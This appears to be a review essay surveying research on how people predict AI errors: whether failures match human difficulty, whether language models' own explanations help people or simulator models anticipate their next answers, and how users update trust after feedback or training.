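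People also judge a chatbot's mistakes by how reasonable they would be for a human. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents wrong answers from a parenting chatbot. They split the parents into two groups, whose answers other parents had rated as equally useless, but one group saw more reasonable mistakes. For example, if someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Expectations of the chatbot fell 80% further in the group that saw less reasonable mistakes, and 39% of that group chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of the other group. The chatbot usually gave useful answers, so many people turned down a good tool because its mistakes seemed unreasonable.

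### Do errors fall where people expect?

The rule that hard questions are hard for AI sometimes holds. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing tasks. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, using survey participants' estimates of the percentage of people who would get it wrong. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, for example, and one 16-letter anagram scores 97.

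Nearly all the models did worse on questions that people find harder, so human difficulty was a useful guide. ChatGPT's flat results on the school test probably differ because of the choice of questions, since both studies included a version of GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues' sums had up to 100 digits, and their science questions went up to graduate level. Human difficulty may help predict a model's success when tasks range from trivial to extreme, but not help much within school mathematics.

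Even so, almost no level of difficulty was free of errors. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions and made little progress on easy ones, although it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% right even at the easiest level. A user who trusted these models with every easy question would therefore have met unexpected failures. Across the three families, models with extra training to follow instructions were right more often, but their errors matched difficulty for humans less closely.

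Older models often failed by giving no usable answer, which made the failure obvious. Newer ones usually failed by giving a plausible wrong answer, and GPT-4 almost never declined to answer. Models were not much more likely to decline hard questions than easy ones. The wording of a question could also matter. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds with "3913 + 92 =", so a person who has seen only one wording can't be sure the result holds for another.

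Zhou and colleagues found that people often accepted wrong answers, so checking the answers may not make up for poor forecasts. Undetected errors were rare enough to be safe only on easy sums and on many anagrams, which are simple to check. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study, similarly found that the share of people who believed their AI-assisted answers exceeded the share who were right by 9.5, 12.8 and 21.5 percentage points on the first three problems.

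### Newer models and experienced users

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Alpaca, BLOOM and the LLaMA models in these studies are all obsolete. Zhou and colleagues also left out models that use external tools or advanced reasoning methods, which they said might behave differently. In a companion document, they collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models. These anecdotes can't show how common the failures were, and those models are now outdated too. The findings about how people generalize may last longer, although Vafa and colleagues expect people's habits to change as they get to know language models better.

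Researchers now often call AI "jagged" because it can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system that performs well on average can still be hard to use if people can't work out where it is reliable. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people's intuitions about how current AI systems generalize from task to task are still far off, but it doesn't measure people's forecasts.

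Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether failures on easy tasks put people off an AI tool more than failures on hard ones. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by a tool to draw diagrams, and staged one, three or five errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a prize of 50 cents if it succeeded.

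People bid 27 cents on average after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If they had multiplied the prize by the success rate they had seen, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. But the bids depended on more than people's forecasts, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have disliked the risk of losing money.

Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only 1 cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But errors on easy diagrams did significantly more to lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them, so the result only partly conflicts with Dreyfuss and Raux's. The errors also followed an obvious pattern, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind unusual errors if they can see where to expect them.

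The exception was people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five errors on easy diagrams, they bid about 9 cents less than people who followed the subject more closely. This suggests that familiarity with AI makes people less inclined to judge it by human standards, but the researchers found the difference in an exploratory subgroup analysis. The difference also doesn't show that better-informed people could predict the tool more accurately.

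There is little direct evidence on whether frequent users predict current models better than novices. In a survey of about 1,500 people, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found no statistical difference between users and non-users in how likely they were to say that generative AI often makes mistakes. Users might still be better at predicting which questions it gets wrong.

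Experience with AI seems to correct some expectations about it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students without access to AI predicted that it would raise their own test scores by 25.5 percentage points. Students with access predicted 3.0 points, close to the actual effect of 3.9. But they still expected it to raise other students' scores by 11.2 points, so they hadn't fully applied what they learned about themselves to others.

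The evidence on specialists is even more indirect. In *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026), four experts and four novices used AI tools to help predict how well models would write code. The study compares their confidence and their ratings of the tools, but for accuracy it relies on participants' own reports, with five of seven saying they had improved. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) reports that experts in a subject were more likely than others to notice when an AI assistant made something up. Their knowledge of the subject could let them spot an error when they read the answer, even if they couldn't have predicted it.

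An older comparison, *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), evaluated predictions of the best scores that AI would reach by mid-2023 on MMLU and on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. AI experts did better than "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, but worse than the combined forecast of the users of Metaculus, a prediction website. Forecasting these overall scores requires a sense of how fast the field is moving, but no knowledge of which questions a particular model will miss.

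## Does a language model's own explanation help people predict its next answer?

People can ask a language model to explain an answer it has given. Researchers call the explanation faithful if it gives the reasons that determined the answer. A faithful explanation should help people predict how the model will answer related questions, but the explanation is more text from the same model and may not be faithful. Researchers can rarely check faithfulness directly, so several teams have tested whether explanations help people, or other language models, predict a model's next answer.

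### Inferring the next answer

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to test free-text explanations with counterfactual simulation. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" too. If the model answers "no", the reader's prediction is wrong, even though the model is right about penguins.

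The test has three steps:

1. Language models write ten follow-up questions that a reader of the explanation should be able to answer on the model's behalf.
2. People decide whether the explanation implies an answer to each follow-up and, if so, which one.
3. The researchers put the follow-ups to the model and compare its answers with the ones people inferred.

Simulation precision is the share of correct inferences:

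precision = follow-ups where the inferred answer matches the model's ÷ follow-ups where people could infer an answer

If people can infer an answer to six of ten follow-up questions and the model gives that answer to five of those six, precision is 83%.

Simulation generality measures how varied those six questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

One of the three similarity measures ignores common words such as "can" and divides the number of words two questions share by the total number of distinct words across the two. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 0.33. If every pair were this similar, generality would be 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. An explanation that applies to many different questions scores higher than one that applies only to questions about birds.

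People disagreed about what they could infer from an explanation. In one example, the model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human was that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some people thought they could infer from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it would compare lifespans. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation doesn't include the lifespan of either animal. Chen and colleagues therefore told people to follow the explanation where it was relevant and to fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge.

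The main human results come from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model reasoned step by step before answering (chain of thought) or justified its answer afterward (a post-hoc explanation).

These figures are hard to interpret because nobody made predictions without the explanations. The models answered about 76% of the StrategyQA questions correctly, so a reader who always expected the correct answer might have scored nearly as well. One check does show that people relied on the explanations. When the researchers had a model write explanations supporting the wrong answer to questions it had answered correctly, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

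Precision also leaves out the follow-ups for which people couldn't infer an answer. These made up about 41% of the StrategyQA follow-ups, although language models had written them so that people could infer the answers. Someone who gets about 80% of the other 59% right and tosses a coin for the rest would be right on 68% of all the follow-ups.

Sensible explanations were no more useful than others for predicting the model's answers. The researchers asked people to rate each explanation for factual correctness and coherence, and these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). Noise in the ratings can't fully account for this, because two people's ratings of the same explanation had a correlation of about 0.38. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would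 expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. Each trial showed them a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer to it and a follow-up question. They had to guess GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, even if they were unsure, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

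There were 50 starter questions, each with seven kinds of follow-up. Three language models wrote one kind each. The other four came from fixed types of edit:

- changing a premise, as in asking whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins if someone altered them to the right size, shape and weight
- adding relevant facts to the question
- replacing a key word with a synonym or a broader term
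- changing a quantifier, as from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?"

| Follow-up | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed premise | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced word | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantifier | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

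Average confidence rose from 3.21, just above "moderately confident", to 4.38, between "confident" and "very confident". Accuracy rose by two percentage points.

A gain that small could easily be due to chance. The paper gives 100 questions for each kind of follow-up, or 700 in total. If people made 700 independent predictions in each phase, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.624 × 0.376 / 700) ≈ 0.026,

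where 0.624 is the average accuracy. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. But 50 starter questions with seven follow-ups each make only 350 items, so the 700 may count both phases. In that case, the interval runs from about −5 to +9.

Comparing the two phases item by item could be more precise, because the same follow-ups appeared in both. With 700 items, a two-point gain would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 7% of the predictions changed between right and wrong. That share is possible but small, given how much people's confidence changed. The predictions also came from only 28 people and 50 starter questions, so they were not fully independent, and the true uncertainty is larger than these formulas give.

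With explanations, people's accuracy rose for five kinds of follow-up, fell for one and stayed the same for another. If explanations had no effect and each of the six changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least five would be rises 11% of the time. The human data therefore don't support the abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for humans as well as for language models. Later in the paper, Hong and Roth call the human improvements modest and uneven, which is a fairer description. Some of the gain could also come from practice, as in Hase and Bansal's study.

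### Explanations that inform and explanations that only persuade

Participants wrote a sentence or two about each guess. Judging by these notes, an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also determined the answer to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned programs that provide free or reduced-price school lunches to eligible students. From this, a participant reasoned that few students are guaranteed lunch at school, and used that to predict the next answer.

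Often the criterion in the explanation didn't cover what the follow-up question had changed. GPT-4 explained that Oscars can't replace bowling pins because they differ in shape, weight and purpose, and because the game would damage them. The follow-up removed the differences in shape and weight but not the difference in purpose, and the explanation didn't indicate which of these matters most. In a similar case about a dealer buying a Boeing 737-800, a participant wrote that they were unsure whether the model would give the same answer once the condition had changed.

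Other explanations made people's predictions worse. One participant first guessed correctly, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous and changed to a wrong answer. The comparison sounded relevant but didn't determine GPT-4's next answer. These are selected cases, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs. But they suggest that a plausible detail can make people surer whether or not it bears on the follow-up question, which could help explain why confidence rose so much more than accuracy.

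Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of this text affect what comes next. They took reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 on simple math problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. The later sentence depended on the deleted one if its meaning changed.

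Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they chose which of four sentences, if deleted, would change a later sentence, and they could see what it would change to. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and neither education nor experience with AI helped. Even on the questions where people agreed most, the most popular choice was usually wrong.

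One problem was about a man who runs 60-meter sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though most readers would pick the earlier sentence that gives the distance. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began to plan what to find first. It might still have stated the distance one sentence later and reached the same total. Levy and colleagues therefore measured something narrower than whether people can predict a final answer, but their result still shows that people can't simply read a model's reasoning as they would a person's.

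### Language models as stand-ins for people

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so most recent studies use an LLM simulator instead of people. Levy and colleagues paid 80 people the equivalent of £11 an hour for a session of about an hour, while *ConSim* reports running 24,560 experimental settings on GPT-4o-mini for about $7.

The January study used simulators as well as people. On average, explanations raised the score of the weaker simulator, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 30 points and that of the stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. Much of this difference from the human result comes from the scoring. The simulators could decline to guess, and declining counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to guess. A simulator's score is therefore

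score = share of questions attempted × accuracy on those questions.

The table shows the results for GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations and the follow-ups that GPT-4 wrote.

| Simulator | Attempted | Right when attempted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no explanation | 56.6% | 84.3% | 47.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with explanation | 91.4% | 88.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1, no explanation | 76.8% | 86.0% | 66.0% |
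| GPT-4.1, with explanation | 91.9% | 88.1% | 80.9% |

The explanations mainly led the simulators to attempt more questions. If they had tossed a coin instead of declining to answer, the gains in this example would have been about 16 and 7 points rather than 33 and 15. Across all the follow-ups to GPT-4's answers, the change in accuracy on attempted questions ranged from a 3-point fall to a 7-point rise.

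Even so, the simulators did far better than people on some questions. With explanations, GPT-4.1 scored 81% on the follow-ups that GPT-4 wrote, while people scored 47%, no better than guessing. The human score comes from a small sample of the questions, and that sample may have been unusually hard.

On the questions that people answered, the weaker simulator matched the person's prediction 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. The stronger simulator averaged 57% in both phases. Two predictors who are right 80% and 63% of the time would agree on 58% of yes/no questions even if their mistakes were independent (0.80 × 0.63 + 0.20 × 0.37). So these simulators may be useful for predicting GPT-4, but they are poor models of how a person predicts it.

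Chen and colleagues found much better agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On StrategyQA, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person and 0.50 between two people. For comparison, 60% agreement on yes/no questions corresponds to a kappa of about 0.2 if both answers are equally common. Agreement was probably higher because Chen and colleagues gave people strict rules for what an explanation implies and tested them on the rules beforehand, so everyone was answering a question of logic. The participants in the January study had to use their own judgment.

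Supporters of LLM simulators often cite *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated an earlier user study with seven language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but some matched people more closely than others. One study is weak support for replacing human participants in general, and *ConSim* acknowledges that there is no proof that humans would rank explanation methods in the same order as its simulators.

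### Simulators that solve the task themselves

In *ConSim*, a simulator reads a description of a task, such as sorting short biographies by profession, and examples of a classifier's labels, then predicts the classifier's labels for new texts. When the labels had their real names, such as "surgeon", adding explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's score as the simulator. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the explanations.

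Poché and colleagues repeated the experiments in September 2026 with four other simulators. Their strongest evidence for this shortcut is the scores above 70% that some simulators reached on balanced test sets from the task and label names alone. Let s be the share of the classifier's correct answers that the simulator matches, and e the share of its errors. Each makes up half the test, so

score = ½s + ½e.

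To score 0.7, a simulator that matches every correct answer (s = 1) must also match 40% of the errors (e = 0.4), which is the minimum mentioned earlier. A simulator that matches only 90% of the correct answers must match half the errors to get the same score.

The content of the explanations mattered surprisingly little. To explain the label "dentist", one method listed words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another listed "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the label, though these words do little to distinguish a dentist from a surgeon. Simulators averaged 71% with both methods. On film reviews, their predictions matched the correct label almost every time, regardless of what else they had seen.

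Giving simulators clearer instructions may not fix this problem. When Poché and colleagues explicitly told their simulators to imitate another model, scores generally fell. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses another kind of instruction, a warning to the simulator that the model it is predicting makes mistakes.

To prevent the shortcut, *ConSim* numbers the labels instead of naming them. Explanations then clearly raise a simulator's score, but they can do this just by revealing the hidden names, as Poché and colleagues' dummy explanation did. Removing the names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because a phrase like "operating room" would still reveal "surgeon".

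These simulators were fairly small and did not reason before answering, so larger ones may use explanations better. Explanations helped most on a set of comments labeled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators couldn't rely on getting the right answer themselves. Poché and colleagues recommend using difficult or unfamiliar tasks like this one and including more of the classifier's errors. They also suggest always testing a dummy method that leaks the labels, since a method that can't beat it may only be leaking the labels too.

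### Tests in which explanations helped

In their second study, from June 2026, Hong and Roth used questions about short Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini was given a passage, a small model's answer to one question about it, and a second question about the same passage. It then predicted the small model's exact answer to the second question. The study covered 1,204 pairs of questions and three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

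Chain-of-thought explanations raised the share of exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while post-hoc explanations raised it by only 3 to 4. Naming the sentence that most influenced the first answer added 10 to 17 points, but the gain fell to about 2 points when another language model rewrote that evidence in more fluent prose.

The large gain from chains of thought conflicts with the January study and with Chen and colleagues, who found little difference between the two kinds of explanation. The passages probably explain the conflict. In one example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the simulator guessed a date. The model had written in its reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. After reading this, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Reasoning like this comes close to answering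 the second question, so it may teach the simulator more about the passage than about the model.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report the most favorable results for recent models. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions described a person by a short list of attributes and asked for a yes/no judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The second question in each pair described a similar case that differed in at most two attributes. Five simulators predicted the model's answer to the second question, with and without its explanation of its first answer.

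The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalized gain is 33%, or 10 of the 30 possible points. Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. The average normalized gain was largest for diabetes (43%) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6%). Perfect prediction was impossible because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question.

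All five simulators were wrong after reading the model's explanation in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

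### Does the explanation have to come from the model itself?

An explanation can raise a simulator's score by revealing something about the particular model or by supplying facts and arguments that would help predict any competent model. Mayne and colleagues separated these effects by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same first answer.

| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's |
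|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations helped more than the substitutes in every family, and the differences are statistically reliable, but the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Hong and Roth found a similar pattern in their June study, with a larger gap. Llama 3's reasoning raised exact matches by 24 points when the simulator was predicting Llama 3, and by an average of 18 points when it was predicting the other two models.

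Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as a sign that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The data fit this, but the advantage could also arise without a model having any access to what happened inside it when it answered. A model that treats chest pain as important evidence of heart disease will tend to mention it in its explanations and rely on it in the next case. Another model may reach the same first answer because of the patient's age, and its explanation will then be a slightly worse guide to the first model's next answer.

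### Would people gain as much?

The type of question explains part of the disagreement between these studies. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, a stated criterion such as age is likely to apply to the next case, because every case has the same few attributes. General-knowledge questions often depend on a fact missing from the explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues object that such questions test the model's knowledge of the world more than its explanation.

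How much an explanation helps also depends on the information the predictor already has. Explanations helped GPT-3.5 Turbo more than they helped GPT-4.1. In *Would this change your answer?*, predictors that already had a transcript of the model's behavior gained nothing from the model's own explanation.

When a model gives a longer answer, its explanation may help people predict the content but not the exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony. Chen and colleagues suggest showing people the model's real output among several fakes and asking them to pick it out.

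The human result from January 2026 doesn't rule out a benefit like the one Mayne and colleagues found, because its confidence interval reaches 7 or 9 points, a range that includes most of the gains in their study. However, the participants were predicting GPT-4, which was already several generations old, and the questions were of the kind on which explanations seem to help least. A study with separate groups would need about 2,300 predictions with explanations and 2,300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gain. A fair comparison would also require people to predict a current model on cases like Mayne and colleagues', where the model's stated reasons could apply again.

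## Learning an AI's errors from feedback, and relearning when the AI changes

After seeing fifty of Vicki's answers, each with immediate feedback, people were much better at predicting its next one. Ordinary users instead notice a mistake now and then, revise their opinion of the system, and keep using it until its developer replaces it with a new version. Several papers from 2026 track how people's expectations change after each success or failure, and older studies followed users for days or weeks.

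### Half as far as Bayes' rule

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with an AI assistant on three tasks of ten trials each: spotting grammar errors, planning a day of travel, and answering questions about photographs. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on photographs. On each trial, people answered the question themselves or left it to the AI, saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and then estimated the AI's chance of being right on the next trial.

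The participants had only one number to learn per task. The AI's errors were random, so nobody could predict which items it would miss. The participants were also judging the AI itself. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), by contrast, 377 people revised their guesses about a photographed person's age after hearing an AI's recommendation.

Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for how far new evidence should move a belief. To apply it, the researchers had to know how firmly each person held their opinion. Before each task, they asked people what they would think of the AI after one right answer and after one wrong answer. From the replies they worked out n, the number of past observations that the person's opinion was worth. On trial t, Bayes' rule then prescribes

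step = (f − b) / (n + t),

where f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is the belief that the rule gives just before that trial.

Suppose someone thinks the AI has a 70% chance of answering correctly, and is as confident in that estimate as if they had seen it answer seven of ten questions correctly. The AI then gets the first question wrong. The estimate should change by (0 − 0.70)/(10 + 1), or −6.4 percentage points, to 63.6%, which is seven right out of eleven. Biswas and colleagues found that people moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule prescribes (a coefficient of 0.52). At that rate, the person in the example would lower their estimate by 3.3 points, to 66.7%.

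The coefficient comes from the strictest version of the analysis, which uses 3,430 updates, fewer than half of the 7,200 trials. This version leaves out people whose answers to the hypothetical questions made no sense, such as those who expected more of the AI after an error than after a success. Looser versions with up to 6,560 updates gave coefficients between 0.47 and 0.49, so the exclusions hardly affect the result.

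The researchers took n from people's own answers, so they didn't impose their own view of how quickly people should lose faith in an AI. People updated about half as much as they had said they would. They may have exaggerated how much a single success or failure would change their minds, which would make their later updates look too small.

People can end up with wrong estimates even when they update as fast as they should. If the person who started at 70% sees the grammar assistant get three of ten right and follows Bayes' rule, they finish at 50% (10/20). That is 20 points too high, because ten trials aren't enough to outweigh a fairly firm initial opinion.

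### Not moving at all

An average of one half could mean that everyone moves their estimate half as far as they should, or that people sometimes move it the full distance and sometimes not at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), by the same researchers, reanalyzes the data from the 240 participants to separate these possibilities. In 67.3% of trials, the person's estimate didn't change. Among the estimates that did change, the coefficient rose from 0.494 to 0.949, close to the full Bayesian step.

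If people had moved on a random third of the trials, the overall coefficient would have been about 0.31 (0.327 × 0.949). It was higher because people were more likely to move when the outcome surprised them, and those are the trials on which Bayes' rule gives the largest steps.

The figure of 0.949 doesn't show that people follow Bayes' rule whenever they pay attention, because selecting the trials on which estimates changed also selects the strongest reactions. Rounding could produce the same pattern. For example, someone might start at 70, privately lower their estimate by three points after each error, and round to the nearest ten when reporting it. They would report no change after the first error and a ten-point drop after the second. Biswas and colleagues therefore conclude only that people's reports stayed flat, since their beliefs may have changed.

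People who never changed an estimate in 30 trials started a task with estimates that were, on average, 29.5 points away from the AI's real accuracy, and they ended it just as far away. Everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. The two groups saw equally surprising outcomes, and neither knowledge of AI nor confidence predicted whose estimates would stay the same during a task.

Someone who doesn't notice an error needs different help from someone who notices it but reacts too weakly. A running count of the AI's successes and failures might help people who don't notice errors, but the experiment didn't include one.

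### Learning what an AI's confidence means

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and the scores are often too high. People could correct for this if they learned how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether 200 participants could learn to do this.

On each of 50 trials, people watched a one-second animation of colored dots. They then saw which color the AI had picked as the most numerous, along with its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. Each color had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help. People learned the outcome immediately after each judgment. The AI was right half the time, so always answering "right" would have scored 50%.

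The researchers assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI. The standard version was probably right when its confidence was above 50%. This threshold was about 75% for the overconfident version and about 25% for the underconfident version. The reversed version was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
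|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people predicted the overconfident and underconfident versions as well as the standard one. An ideal predictor would have scored 97%.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two numbers. If c is the AI's confidence and v is the chance that a person gives it of being right, then

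ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c)).

Here b measures the person's general trust in the AI, and w measures how much weight they give the AI's confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. It matches 75% of the individual judgments people made.

People began with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69, so they treated a confidence score of 60% as a 71% chance that the AI was right. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. People had learned to trust the AI's middling scores less and its highest scores more. They now treated a score of 60% as only about a 32% chance that the AI was right, and a score of 90% as almost 99%, up from 89%.

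The reversed AI was much harder to learn. Accuracy in the first ten trials was below 50% because people assumed that higher confidence meant a better answer. In the last 20 trials, 44% of this group still scored 60% or less, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. For those who failed, w ended near zero, meaning they had dropped that assumption but had not learned that higher confidence meant a worse answer.

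The confidence scores in this experiment were far more informative than many real ones. For example, a bar chart of Vicki's top five probabilities barely helped people predict its failures. Real users also seldom find out within seconds whether an answer was right. The results show that people can learn a simple distortion when feedback is immediate and the signal is strong.

### Choosing examples that show where an AI fails

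People learn an AI's errors slowly from whichever ones happen to turn up if it fails on only a few kinds of question. A teacher who already knows where the AI fails can choose better examples. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, wrote a program that chooses such examples.

The program assumes that a person facing a new question remembers similar examples from the lesson and does what was right in those cases. If nothing similar comes to mind, they do what they would have done without the lesson. The program considers each possible example together with the range of questions it should stand for, and picks the one that would prevent the most mistakes. It then repeats the process to find the next example. Mozannar and colleagues prove that

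improvement from the chosen examples ≥ (1 − 1/e) × improvement from the best possible set,

where 1 − 1/e is about 63%. The proof requires that learners never apply a lesson to questions it doesn't fit.

To test the method, the researchers sorted questions about Wikipedia passages into 11 topics, such as soccer and music. They simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty people each worked through nine examples in four steps:

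1. They answered the question themselves.
2. They saw the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. They looked at two contrasting examples and a list of the words most typical of that kind of question.
4. They wrote down a lesson about when to rely on the AI.

They then had 15 new questions, which they could either answer or hand to the AI without seeing its answer.

Only 25 of the 50 wrote the right lessons, which all had the form "the AI is good at this topic" or "the AI is bad at this topic". Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of its topic. For example, someone might write that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about musicians. So the assumption behind the proof did not hold for many learners. In a comparison group, whose examples were chosen by a method based on LIME, 14 of 50 people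 wrote the right lessons. That group didn't get the contrasting examples or the word lists, so the better choice of examples may not fully explain the difference.

Mozannar and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct one. The group they taught averaged 58.2 and the untaught group averaged 57.6. But the untaught group had an advantage because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Within the taught group, people who wrote the right lessons averaged 62.8 and the others averaged 53.5. Some of that gap may exist because careful people write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly.

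Even people who had written down the right lessons didn't always follow them. The AI was perfect on some topics and very bad on others, yet its answers averaged only 53.4 on the questions people handed to it. People had to recognize a question's topic and then apply a rule they had written several minutes earlier, and they could fail at either step.

### Written rules

Many people hadn't found the right words for a lesson, so a later system supplied them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first recorded when untrained people relied on an AI. Their program then searched for groups of similar cases in which people made the wrong choice about relying on it, and a language model described each group. The program looked for cases that fitted the description but lay outside the group, or that were in the group but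 didn't fit the description, and the language model used them to improve the wording. One final description was of driving on a clear, uncongested highway at night in various kinds of weather.

The researchers call the training session onboarding, after the introduction a new employee gets. For each group of cases, a person tried one example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read the description and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. Afterward, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

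About 50 people in each condition looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition network. Others answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw the recommendations on the screen during the test.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
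| After onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
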